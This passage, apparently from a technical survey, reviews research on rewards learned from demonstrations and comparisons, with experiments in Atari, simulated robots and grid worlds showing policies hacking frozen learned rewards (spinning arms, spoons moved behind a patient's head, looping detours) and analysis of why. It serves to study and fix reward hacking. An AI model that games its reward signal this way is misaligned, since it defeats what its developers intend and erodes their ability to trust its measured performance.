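Learning from demonstrations requires a model of how the expert plans, including how much they discount future rewards, what they believe about chance events and which options they have. Learning from comparisons of outcomes requires less, because someone can recognise a good result without knowing how to achieve it. Regret-based comparisons lose some of this advantage because they assume that people can recognise optimal decisions. Knox and colleagues liken this to the usual assumption that demonstrators can make nearly optimal decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument also applies to comparisons, because the same answers fit a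 person who picks the option they think is better and a person with opposite preferences who always picks the one they think is worse.

Some errors do much more damage than others under hard optimisation. An exaggerated spill penalty makes the tea robot too cautious, but the loss per run is limited. If the floor dries until the robot slips only 2% of the time, the true value of crossing is 9.4, but a robot whose learned penalty is 60 still takes the hall and loses 0.4. A loop with a positive reward is worse because the agent can collect the reward repeatedly, so the loss grows as long as the task lasts. Learning from demonstrations with the wrong discount can also create such loops, since the agent may collect a state's bonus on every visit.

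None of these theorems shows whether demonstrations or comparisons are better. Skalse and Abate analyse only demonstrations, and Knox and colleagues compare two models of comparisons. A ranking would also depend on how far people depart from each model in a given task, which no proof can determine. If the model of the person is doubtful, a learner with demonstrations can still fall back on matching the expert, but a learner with only comparisons has no expert policy to match.

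## Simulations that train a new policy on a frozen learned reward

The proofs show which errors a learned reward can contain, but not how often training produces them or how much they lower the policy's true reward. Simulations can measure both, because the researcher chooses the true reward and hides it from the learner. The most direct experiment, a retraining test, has four steps.

1. Learn a reward from demonstrations or comparisons, usually alongside a policy.
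2. Freeze the reward.
3. Train a new policy on it from a random start.
4. Score the new policy with the true reward.

*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) calls the new policy the relearner and the original policy the sampler, because the original policy's behaviour supplies the recordings for comparison. The paper points out that earlier work had mostly reported the sampler's performance.

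A sampler, the policy trained alongside a learned reward, can do well even if the final reward is bad. Each reward update only has to correct what the sampler is doing at the time, so the final reward may be of little use to a new policy that starts out behaving differently. GAIL is the extreme case, because its finished classifier gives the same score everywhere the expert goes. This is a problem for a developer who wants to train a stronger policy on the reward later or use the reward in a new environment, but not for one who only wants the sampler.

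A relearner may score poorly because it hacked the proxy reward or because it never found the behaviour that the proxy rewards. In the first case, the proxy reward rises while the true reward falls. In the second, both stay low, which can happen even with a perfect reward if the task is hard to explore. Researchers can tell these cases apart by plotting both rewards during training and by training another policy on the true reward to see what the algorithm can achieve.

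### Frozen rewards in Atari games

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, ran this test on nine video games. They used the game score as the true reward and blacked it out on the screen so the agent could not read it.

The demonstrations served mainly to train the policy. An expert game tester recorded three to nine episodes of each game, and the agent learned to copy them before it received any reward. During later training, a penalty kept the agent from valuing other actions above the expert's in the recorded situations.

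The reward model, a neural network whose only input was the screen, was trained mainly on comparisons between two clips of 25 steps, or about 1.7 seconds each. The agent trained for 50 million steps with up to 6,800 labels, most of them on its own recent behaviour. In most runs a program with access to the score chose the better clip, and in some a person did. One variant also trained the reward model on demonstrations, by pairing clips from early training with clips from the expert and automatically labelling the expert's as better.

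| Game | Expert's average | Comparisons only | Comparisons and demonstrations | True reward and demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | no figure given | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | no progress | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
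| Private Eye | 72,415 | no progress | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 | 12,400 |

The scores for combining comparisons with demonstrations come from the variant with automatic labels. Demonstrations helped most in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Q\*bert. The first three are hard to explore, so an agent without demonstrations rarely produces a clip worth preferring. In Enduro, demonstrations lowered the score because the expert played poorly. With only about 1,000 comparisons, the combined method beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games.

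All these scores come from policies trained alongside their reward models. Ibarz and colleagues also took the reward model from the best run in each game, froze it and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than the original ones in any game, although a finished reward should make learning easier. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In these three games the predicted reward kept rising while the game score collapsed, so the agents were hacking the reward, not only failing to explore.

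Ibarz and colleagues attribute the weakness to timing. With synthetic labels, the learned reward generally followed the score well over 1,000 steps but less closely over 25, and an agent can exploit a reward that comes at the wrong moment. This error is easy to miss in comparisons because they show which clip contains more reward, not when the reward occurs. Suppose an agent scores by picking up a key, but the model gives the reward one step early, when the agent is next to the key. If the agent always goes on to take the key, a clip can expose the mistake only if it starts or ends between those two steps. A new agent could stay next to the key and collect the reward at every step without scoring.

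Co-training would soon correct this error, because the trick would appear in the clips and the annotator would rate it poorly. Ibarz and colleagues did see scores drop temporarily during co-training while the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels were noisy, but they found persistent hacking only when they froze the comparison feedback. Since the frozen rewards came from successful runs, this contrast is good evidence that a successful run can leave behind a hackable reward. It is weaker evidence of how often this happens, because they tested one reward per game and show training curves from only one run for each of the three games.

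*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) deliberately uses hacking to find errors in a hand-written reward. The method trains a policy on that reward, and people compare the policy's behaviour with that of a safe reference policy. It uses these comparisons to learn a correction that mostly lowers the reward of overrated steps, then repeats the cycle with the corrected reward. On a set of tasks known for reward hacking, the method needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch.

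New comparisons cannot fix errors that come from the comparisons themselves. In Seaquest, the co-trained agent scored 500, compared with 12,400 for an agent trained on the true reward, partly because the labels did not show how much more rescuing divers was worth than shooting enemies. Because the labelling program made no mistakes, it gave the same answer for 10 points against 11 as for 10 against 100, a weakness of noiseless comparisons that the proofs predict.

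Human annotators introduced other errors. The agents they trained did clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge than those trained by the program. In Breakout and Pong, the annotators cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so an agent could sometimes gain by dropping the ball to get an easy hit at the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the character died, although the game does not penalise dying, and the agent became passive. Mislabelling, at a rate of 5% to 10%, also contributed. More labels from the same people would average out the random mistakes, but probably not their preference for hitting the ball.

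### Why a good sampler can leave a bad reward

McKinney and colleagues studied what makes retraining failures more or less severe. They generated all their labels by applying the Bradley-Terry model to the true reward, so the noise model assumed in training was exactly right. The failures they observed must therefore come from limited data or from how the reward model was built and trained, not from a wrong model of how people choose.

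Their main task was HalfCheetah, in which a simulated two-legged robot gets a reward for running forwards, minus a penalty for effort. The reward model learned from 2,000 comparisons of 50-step fragments, collected in 50 rounds. The researchers kept the number of comparisons fixed and varied how long the sampler trained. When the sampler trained for 1 million steps in total, it had 20,000 steps to improve before each new batch of 40 comparisons. When it trained for 8 million, it had 160,000. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five relearners on each.

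Samplers that trained for longer ran better, but the relearners trained on their rewards ran worse. A developer who judged the rewards by how well the samplers ran would have preferred the rewards that were worst for training a new policy.

In a second task, "stay inside", an agent moves around a 20 × 20 grid. A wall with a narrow gap divides the grid into an inside and an outside, and the true reward favours staying inside. The reward model learned from 2,500 comparisons. Because the grid is small, the researchers could calculate the relearner's policy instead of training it, so poor exploration cannot explain the failures.

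In 20 runs with a single reward network, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. When the reward was instead the average output of an ensemble of five networks, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers did about as well with one network as with five, so evaluating only the samplers would not have revealed the ensemble's benefit.

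The samplers spent most of their time inside the room, so few comparisons constrained the reward outside it. The neural network still assigned a reward to every cell, and some of its arbitrary values for outside cells were higher than any inside. Suppose the reward inside is 2 and each of 200 outside cells gets a random reward with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the 200 is then about 2.7 on average, so an optimal policy usually leaves the room. Averaging five networks with independent errors reduces the standard deviation to 0.45 and the highest value to about 1.2, so the policy stays inside. Averaging does not help if all five networks make the same mistake.

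The ensemble result may not carry over to larger tasks. McKinney and colleagues warn that their experiments used simple true rewards, and that the choices that helped there may not help at a larger scale.

### Data that contain only good behaviour

McKinney and colleagues suspect that the HalfCheetah rewards became worse because the comparisons became less varied. In one example, with 1 million steps of sampler training, the compared fragments ranged from poor runs to good ones. In another, with 8 million steps, the sampler improved so quickly that most fragments showed good running. A relearner starts with random movements and must learn that a clumsy step forward is better than none. Comparisons between two fast runs contain almost no information about that, so the reward model can overfit to fast running and give poor guidance to a policy that can't yet run.

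The paper presents this as a hypothesis, and one of its own results complicates it. On a 10 × 10 grid, longer sampler training moved the learned reward away from the true one, as measured by a distance that ignores potential shaping and scale, but the relearners trained on that reward did no worse. The HalfCheetah experiment also changed the whole course of the sampler's training, not just the mix of fragments. A more direct test would keep the sampler the same and vary only the share of good runs among the compared fragments.

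Demonstrations are even more concentrated on good behaviour, because they come from experts. But the HalfCheetah result does not show that rewards learned from demonstrations fail retraining more often, because its comparisons are mostly between examples of good behaviour. The IRL loop and GAIL compare the expert's behaviour with the learner's own, including its poor early attempts.

A policy's first attempts protect the final reward only if the reward still reflects them. If a GAIL classifier trains only on expert demonstrations and the current policy's latest behaviour, both will eventually show near-expert behaviour. The classifier may then lose what it learned from untrained policies, as the HalfCheetah reward model seems to have done. Keeping old attempts in the training data should reduce this loss. These are predictions from how the methods work, and McKinney and colleagues, who studied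 only rewards learned from comparisons, did not test them.

### Rewards from demonstrations in a changed environment

Retraining tests for demonstrations often change the environment as well, because a reward has its clearest advantage over a copied policy where the copy no longer works. The best-known tests are those of Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that introduced AIRL. In its basic form, AIRL learns a function f that only records the expert's choices in one environment, so it gives no guidance once different actions are needed. Fu and colleagues therefore split it into two parts:

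$$f(s,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

The function g depends only on the current state and is the reward to keep. The function h absorbs potential shaping, and the researcher discards it after training.

Suppose an expert in a maze always goes round the left side of a wall to reach a goal. A reward that depends on actions can explain this by rewarding each turn the expert takes. If the left side is then blocked and the right side opened, a policy trained on that reward still heads left and gets stuck. A state-only reward depends only on where the agent is, so it has to explain the route by how good each place is. Fu and colleagues prove that the state-only reward then equals the true reward plus a constant, if the true reward also depends only on the state and all the environment's states are linked. Two states are linked if the agent can reach both in one step from some third state,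 or if a chain of such links connects them.

They tested this on such a maze, and only AIRL with a state-only reward consistently led new policies to the goal. They also trained a simulated four-legged robot, the ant, to run forwards, then shrank and disabled two of its legs. The table gives the average true reward over five runs with the damaged ant. GAN-GCL is a similar adversarial method that classifies whole trajectories.

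| How the damaged ant's policy was obtained | True reward |
|---|---|
| Trained on the true reward | 315.5 |
| Trained on AIRL's state-only reward | 130.3 |
| Trained on GAN-GCL's state-only reward | −43.4 |
| Trained on GAN-GCL's state-action reward | −44.8 |
| GAIL's policy for the healthy ant, not retrained | −58.8 |

The new policy turned the ant to face forwards and crawled on its two working legs, behaviour that appeared in none of the demonstrations. It still scored less than half as much as a policy trained on the true reward. The final scores are not enough to tell whether the policy exploited an error in the learned reward or the learned reward was hard to optimise.

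Restricting the reward to states can also lower performance. On the ordinary HalfCheetah task, with the environment unchanged, AIRL scored 1,840 with an unrestricted reward and only 892 with a state-only one, probably because the true reward includes a penalty for effort, which depends on the action. Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, call the restriction a strict assumption. They instead give an ensemble of classifiers both states and actions, compressed to keep as little information as possible about the environment's dynamics. On four simulated tasks with changed dynamics, their rewards matched the true one better than those of earlier adversarial methods and produced higher returns.

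### Attempts to repeat the transfer result

*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites three papers from 2020 to 2022 as reporting that AIRL's rewards transferred poorly. All three replaced AIRL's original training algorithm with soft actor-critic (SAC), which learns from less experience. One of them, *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), nevertheless presents its learned reward as useful under changed dynamics.

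SAC gives the policy a bonus for random actions, and Zhang and colleagues argue that this bonus contaminates the learned reward. In their derivation, AIRL with SAC recovers

$$g(s) = r(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[F(s')\big] - F(s) + \gamma\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi^*(a' \mid s')\big],$$

where r is the true reward, F is some function of the state, and α is the weight of the bonus. The last term depends on how the expert acts in the original environment, so it can mislead a policy somewhere else.

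To fix this, they learn the reward with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which has no such bonus in their formulation, and use SAC only to train the new policy. They tried three changes of maze and two changes to the ant. In all five, the new policies did almost as well as policies trained on the true reward, while rewards learned with SAC transferred badly. This supports Fu and colleagues' original claim, at least for tasks of this kind.

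The same experiments show why a retraining test needs a policy trained on the true reward for comparison. The reward learned with PPO did well in the simplest maze when PPO also trained the new policy, but in the other tasks it did clearly worse than when SAC trained the new policy. A researcher who had tried only PPO might have mistaken a weakness of the algorithm for a flaw in the reward.

The theory is less settled than these results suggest. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, attribute poor transfer to variance in training. They replace Fu and colleagues' linking condition with one on the matrix P − I, where P holds the probabilities of moving between states under the expert's policy and I is the identity matrix. The rank of P − I must be one less than the number of states, and they argue that large environments with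 random transitions almost always meet this condition. But neither condition seems to be enough when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose the agent has two actions and, from every state, either action can lead to any state, with the same probabilities for both actions. Both conditions hold, yet the expert's choices provide no information about the reward, because they don't affect which state comes next. Any error in the learned reward could then show up in a new environment where the two actions have different effects.

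Demonstrations from several environments address this gap, as they did for the gamble with changed odds, but collecting them takes a lot of work. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) reduces this work by choosing where the expert should demonstrate next. The method cycles through the available environments to get a first estimate of the reward, then picks those that would most reduce uncertainty about it. The paper proves a bound on the number of demonstrations needed for transfer to any dynamics, and in its experiments the method needed significantly fewer than the alternatives.

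### A test with real ships

Most demonstrations in these experiments come from simulated experts, but Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (2026), in *Does Latent Context Help?*, used 3,186 real voyages by 202 cargo ships and tankers in the Canadian Arctic. They divided the sea into hexagons about 7 km wide and learned several rewards from the ships' routes, including a linear one with MCE IRL and a nonlinear one with AIRL. They judged each reward by how well it predicted the next moves of ships left out of the training data, how realistic its complete routes were, and how well a new PPO agent did when trained on it.

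The nonlinear reward was much better at predicting single moves, but the complete routes it produced were at least 12 times as long as the real ones. The linear reward produced the most realistic routes, at 0.77 times the real length, but did worst at prediction and retraining. New agents trained on the frozen AIRL reward reached their destination in 59% of voyages. A developer who chose a reward by its accuracy on recorded moves would have chosen one that produces wandering routes. The wandering resembles the corridor example, in which a small positive reward for every step made it worthwhile to keep moving.

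With real ships, however, nobody knows the true reward, so the test cannot measure regret. It counts an agent that reaches port through dangerous ice as a success, even though a crew wants more than to arrive. The test can still show that a learned reward fails to produce sensible voyages.

*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) also evaluates a finished reward by how well it supports control. In a simulated maze and a simulated kitchen, its rewards gave the best or nearly the best results in most settings. For two harder manipulation tasks, the paper tests only whether the reward distinguishes good trajectories from bad ones. This test is much easier to pass because a reward can rank every recorded trajectory correctly and still overrate an unrecorded one.

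### Limits of the retraining test

Passing the test shows only that one algorithm, with one amount of training, did not find a damaging error in the reward. Checking a co-trained reward only on the policy trained alongside it is an even weaker test, because that policy helped shape the reward's training data.

The tasks are also small. HalfCheetah's true reward is almost linear in the robot's observations and actions, and a grid of 400 cells gives a learned reward far fewer inputs to get wrong than the texts a language model can write. Programs supplied most of the labels, so those labels lack the human errors that did so much damage in Breakout and Pong. Failure rates measured under these conditions should not be read as estimates for rewards learned from people.

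The results also do not show whether demonstrations or comparisons produce better rewards. Ibarz and colleagues and McKinney and colleagues retrained policies in the same environment, on rewards learned mainly from comparisons. Fu and colleagues learned rewards from demonstrations and changed the environment, which is a harder test. A fair test would be to learn one reward from each kind of data, in the same task and with equal human effort, then freeze both rewards and train new policies on them with the same algorithm, in the original environment and in a changed one.

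## Simulations that trace which wrong cues a learned reward contains

In a simulation, researchers can look directly for the errors in a learned reward that cause a policy to lose true reward. They change one input feature at a time, record how the learned reward changes, and check whether the policy's behaviour exploits that feature. Retraining tests on a frozen learned reward measure the size of the loss but don't identify the error behind it.

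### Accurate on recordings, wrong under optimisation

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) traces which wrong cues enter rewards learned from comparisons, using three main tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot arm brings a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm.

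The researchers recorded an expert policy while replacing between none and all of its actions with random ones, so the recordings ranged from expert to random behavior. They compared every pair among 40, 120 or 324 recordings, which gave 780, 7,140 or 52,326 comparisons, and used the true reward to label each one without error. They then froze the reward learned from these comparisons and trained a new policy on it. The table shows the results for the largest dataset, averaged over three runs.

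| | Reacher | Feeding | Itch Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out pairs | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| Success of policy trained on learned reward | 10% | 60% | 1% |
| Success of policy trained on true reward | 83% | 99% | 97% |
| Learned reward of the first policy | 45.0 | 277.2 | 16.6 |
| Learned reward of the second policy | 3.4 | 124.0 | 10.3 |

The last two rows show that the learned reward gave the worse policy the higher score in every task. The policies were therefore hacking the learned reward, not failing because of poor optimisation.

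More data did not reliably help. In Reacher, going from the smallest dataset to the largest raised accuracy from 93.9% to 96.6%, but the policy's average true reward fell from −13.3 to −42.7. In Feeding, the same increase raised the success rate from 6% to 60%. In HalfCheetah, the running task, the learned reward clearly scored a bad policy above a better one only when trained on the smallest dataset. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed, one of the reward model's inputs.

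To find the features responsible, they calculated how much the learned reward changed when each input changed slightly. Reacher's true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the effort used, but the reward model also received joint speeds. In the recordings, fast rotation was correlated with slightly higher reward, so the model gave speed a small positive weight. The policy folded its arm and spun much faster than in any typical recording, so it received a large learned reward despite the small weight.

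In Feeding, the learned reward misused a relevant feature, the spoon's position. Let d be that position in centimetres, negative in front of the mouth, zero at the mouth and positive behind it. A reward of −|d| correctly favours the mouth, while a reward of d keeps increasing as the spoon moves past it. The two rewards are identical in front of the face, where nearly all the recordings were made. The learned reward resembled d, so the policy moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. At 20 cm behind the mouth, this simplified proxy gives 20, while the correct reward is −20.

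The held-out pairs could not expose such errors because they came from the same kind of recording as the training pairs. Most were probably also easy to rank. If the six levels of randomness had equal shares of the recordings, about 85% of the held-out pairs compared two different levels, and a crude measure of competence would rank many of those correctly.

### What makes the errors worse

The irrelevant features in these tasks were part of the simulators' ordinary observations. When Tien and colleagues removed them from the reward model's input one by one, performance in Reacher improved almost linearly. Removing them did not help in Feeding, because the model misused the spoon's position relative to the mouth, a feature it needed.

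Hiding a relevant feature from the reward model also hurt performance. In one version of Feeding, a policy trained with a reward model that could observe the food succeeded 97% of the time, but one trained with a reward model that could not succeeded only 4% of the time. The second policy brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time with the same limited view, so the missing information was necessary for learning the reward but not for doing the task.

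The reward model failed on the Itch Scratching task even when its inputs contained all the relevant information. A successful scratch requires contact close to the target, at a new point each time, without too much force. The model did not learn to combine these conditions, even with more data, a larger network and no irrelevant features. Performance rose sharply once the researchers added an input that indicated whether a scratch had occurred.

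Bradley-Terry noise in the labels made the resulting policies far worse, even though it reversed fewer than 3% of the labels and accuracy on held-out pairs was at least as high as with perfect labels. The proofs that such noise is useful assume many labels for every pair, but here each pair had only one.

A larger reward network did not reliably help either. In one test, Tien and colleagues measured the distance between learned and true rewards with a method that ignores shaping and scale. The larger network was closer to the true reward than the smaller one on the recordings (0.21 against 0.23), but further from it on the behaviour of the optimised policies (0.71 against 0.60).

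### Remedies for comparison rewards

Tien and colleagues found that penalising the policy for leaving the recorded behaviour made performance worse at every penalty strength they tried. They trained a classifier to distinguish recorded behaviour from the optimised policy's, and subtracted a penalty based on its output. They suggest that the frozen classifier gave the policy another learned function to exploit.

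They also tried collecting new comparisons. In each of 50 rounds, they took ten recordings of the latest policy, compared them with each other and with the old recordings, and updated the reward. The policies remained poor. This suggests that co-training does not always repair a reward, though the paper presents the test as preliminary.

Another approach is to ask people why they prefer a recording. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, give the example of a robot that should pick up a box large enough for toys. In every comparison the large box is red and the small one is blue, so nobody can tell from the answers whether size or colour matters. A reward learned from them may favour red boxes instead of large ones, a mistake that *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024)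 calls reward confusion. According to *DynaCF* (2026), reward models for text have the same problem when they favour length or formatting.

The method of Hwang and colleagues, ReCouPLe, uses a language model to turn a reason, such as "it picks up the large box", into a vector ψ. A second network turns each recording τ into a vector φ(τ), which the method splits into a part that points along the reason and a remainder:

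$$\phi_{\parallel}(\tau) = \frac{\phi(\tau)\cdot\psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_{\perp}(\tau) = \phi(\tau) - \phi_{\parallel}(\tau).$$

Training requires the reward from the first part to explain the preference. In one version, training also pushes the remainder to give both recordings equal reward, so that colour cannot explain the choice. The researchers tested the rewards on recordings with the colours swapped and on new tasks. They report up to 1.5 times the accuracy of other methods when the data changed, and up to twice the policy performance on new tasks.

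The reasons people give can only separate features that they distinguish in words. "The spoon is closer to the mouth" would fit both d and −|d| when the spoon is in front of the face, so this reason probably would not have prevented the Feeding error. A few recordings of a spoon behind the head would have shown the difference between the two features.

### Recognising the expert by irrelevant details

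In adversarial imitation, the classifier can use any difference between the expert's recordings and the policy's as a cue. Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) showed in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* how this can ruin a reward. People used a hand controller to record 100 demonstrations per task with a simulated robot arm. The classifier received camera images. The true reward was one point for each step in which the task was solved, up to 200.

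On a task that required lifting a red block, an improved version of GAIL scored about 165. When the researchers added two irrelevant blocks, its score fell to about 30. The classifier had memorised the starting positions of the blocks in all 100 demonstrations and could identify the expert's recordings perfectly.

Two further tests support this explanation. The agent learned much better when its training runs started from block positions copied from the demonstrations, so that position no longer identified the expert. The classifier also labeled 25 new human demonstrations as the agent's. Żołna and colleagues point out that general methods against overfitting cannot solve the problem, because the classifier needs information about block positions to reward lifting a block.

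The agent could not exploit this cue because it had no control over where the blocks started, but it lost the reward's guidance. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) explains that a classifier that perfectly separates expert and policy gives the policy a nearly constant reward. Żołna and colleagues simulated this extreme by giving every expert image a reward of 1 and every agent image a reward of 0. On simple lifting, the agent still reached about half the score of their own method, presumably because its training data included the expert's recordings. It made no progress when the extra blocks were present.

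The problem grows as the policy improves. An untrained arm waves about, so the classifier can easily distinguish it from an expert by its movements. Once the arm lifts blocks competently, its movements no longer help much, and the classifier has to rely on details such as the background.

Żołna and colleagues' method, TRAIL, trains the classifier to ignore such details. It collects images in which neither the expert nor the agent has begun the task, such as the first ten images of each run. Only irrelevant details can distinguish these images. If G measures how well the classifier separates expert images from agent images, TRAIL maximises

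$$G(\text{all images}) - \mathbf{1}\big[\text{accuracy on early images} \ge \tfrac12\big]\; G(\text{early images}),$$

where the bracket equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. TRAIL also ends the agent's runs early, so that most successes in the training data come from the expert and success remains a useful cue.

With the irrelevant blocks present, TRAIL scored about 180. It also matched the human demonstrators on four other manipulation tasks and still worked when the robot's gripper had a different colour in the demonstrations. But without random distortions of the images during training, it scored only about 10 with the irrelevant blocks present.

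If the demonstrations come from several settings, differences between the settings can expose irrelevant cues. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) proposes a training penalty based on this idea. The penalty favours cues that identify the expert in every setting.

It can be hard to tell which cue a classifier relies on. In *KlaskTron-IL*, Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026) trained GAIL on a two-player table game in which each player moves a peg to hit a ball. When they varied only the distance between peg and ball, the classifier consistently rated closer pegs as more expert-like. But its output changed only from 0.50 to 0.52, and the policy learned to stay passively near the centre.

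The classifier could have used the size of the actions as a shortcut to tell the expert from the GAIL policy. The expert never moved faster than 0.2 m/s, while the policy moved at its limit of 1.0 m/s on almost every step. Sohm and colleagues therefore do not claim to know why the policy failed. This difference in speed would have separated the two almost perfectly, but the classifier's accuracy was only 55% to 60% during training, which suggests that it did not make full use of the difference.

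### Rewards that favour long or short episodes

Adversarial imitation can also fail because of the formula that turns the classifier's output D into a reward: the positive −log(1 − D) favours long episodes and the negative log D short ones. This happens because standard implementations give zero reward after an episode ends. If every step has a reward of c, an episode of T steps returns

$$c\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma},$$

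which grows with T when c is positive and shrinks when c is negative. Even when the policy copies the expert perfectly and D is ½ everywhere, each step has a reward of 0.69 under the positive formula and −0.69 under the negative one.

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, illustrate the positive case with a task that has a start, a middle and a goal. The expert goes from the start to the middle and then to the goal. Another policy goes back to the start once before finishing. Against this policy, the best possible classifier gives D = ½ for moving from start to middle, ⅔ for moving from middle to goal, and 0 for going back, which the expert never does. With natural logarithms, the positive rewards are 0.69, 1.10 and 0. At a discount of 0.99 the returns are

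$$\begin{aligned}\text{expert:}\quad & 0.69 + 0.99 \times 1.10 \approx 1.78,\\ \text{one loop:}\quad & 0.69 + 0 + 0.98 \times 0.69 + 0.97 \times 1.10 \approx 2.44.\end{aligned}$$

The classifier correctly classifies going back as wrong, but the formula cannot penalise it. The detour is a hack in the strict sense because it raises the learned reward and delays the goal.

The same bias explains why an agent given a fixed positive reward can appear competent in Hopper. Kostrikov and colleagues' agent reached about a third of the expert's score there with an untrained classifier that always output ½.

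A neutral reward, log D − log(1 − D), can be positive or negative. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* analyses an idealised classifier that always recognises the expert's actions. Suppose it gives R for an expert action and 0 for any other. An agent that stops one step before the goal and alternates between wrong and right actions for ever earns more than the expert whenever

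$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma^2} > 1,$$

which means any discount factor above about 0.62. If wrong actions instead give −R, the loop is always worse than finishing.

The paper tested this in five small grid worlds. In Empty and DoorKey, an episode ends early only if the agent reaches the goal. In the other three, it can also end in failure, for instance when the agent opens the wrong door or steps into lava. The table gives success rates over 60 test runs per method. In the fourth row, the method also learns a reward for the time after the episode ends.

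| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, −log(1 − D) | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Negative, log D | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Negative, untrained classifier | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| Learned reward after the end | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| Neutral | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

Positive rewards failed almost everywhere, and the agents kept going until the time limit. An agent with an untrained negative reward solved Empty every time, because reaching the goal was the only way to stop the penalties. The neutral reward did best overall, but its lead over the negative reward was modest given that there were 60 runs from three training seeds.

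Neutral rewards can still be mostly negative early in training, when the classifier easily recognises the policy's behaviour and D is low. At D = 0.1, for example, the neutral reward is −2.2 per step. Kostrikov and colleagues observe that agents then often learn to end the episode early instead of imitating the expert. In driving simulation, a collision can end the episode, and *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation* (2025) explains that a stronger classifier leaves the policy with less incentive to avoid collisions. The paper offsets the reward by an amount that adapts to the classifier's confidence.

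Kostrikov and colleagues correct the bias at its source by replacing the automatic zero after an episode with a learned reward. The classifier receives "the episode has ended" as a state of its own, and the last step T returns

$$r(s_T,a_T) + \sum_{t>T}\gamma^{\,t-T}\,r(s_{\text{end}}).$$

If the expert finishes quickly, the state after the episode ends resembles expert behavior, so the agent is rewarded for reaching it. On two tasks where a robot arm had to reach or push a block quickly, this method learned from human demonstrations, while the ordinary positive reward failed completely.

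But using the same state to mark the end of every episode does not distinguish success from failure. This may explain the low score in GoToDoor, where opening any of four doors ends the episode but only the red one counts as success, although that test used a modified, slower version of the method. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) adds that the method requires changing the environment.

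No formula is best for all demonstrations. Orsini and colleagues found that, when the reward after the end of an episode was learned, the neutral formula did best with demonstrations from trained agents and the positive one with human demonstrations. They had only two human datasets. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) uses a language model to search for better formulas.

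### Cues of being preferred and cues of being the expert

An adversarial reward picks up features that accompany the expert, while a reward learned from comparisons picks up features that accompany the preferred recordings. Suppose the tea robot's expert always carries a blue cup and the robot a white one. The adversarial classifier can identify the expert by the cup. If people compare only the robot's own runs, the cup is white in every recording, so its colour cannot explain any preference. But if the robot happens to move faster in its better runs, the reward model may learn to reward speed.

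The protection disappears if the comparisons pair an expert's recordings with an agent's, as in one variant of the Atari experiments. A reward model trained on such pairs could learn to recognise the expert, as a classifier does. The same could happen with texts if those written by humans and by language models differ in ways unrelated to quality.

The damage from a wrong cue depends on whether the policy can control it. A spinning arm can collect more reward by spinning faster, but a cue based on where the blocks start gives the arm no useful signal because it cannot choose their positions. If the policy can copy a cue that identifies the expert, the cue stops distinguishing the two, and further classifier training should reduce its weight. The positive formula's bias survives that training, because even a perfect classifier cannot give a wasted step a negative reward.

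Part of this contrast arises because Tien and colleagues froze the reward in their main experiments, while Żołna and colleagues kept updating theirs. Freezing is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since 50 rounds of new comparisons did not fix Tien and colleagues' policies.

The remedies that worked best against wrong cues gave the learner information that its original data lacked. ReCouPLe needs a person to state the reason for a preference. TRAIL needs a designer who knows that the opening images contain nothing relevant to the task. If the starting position does matter, TRAIL could train the classifier to ignore something important.

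## Language-model tests of rewards learned from comparisons

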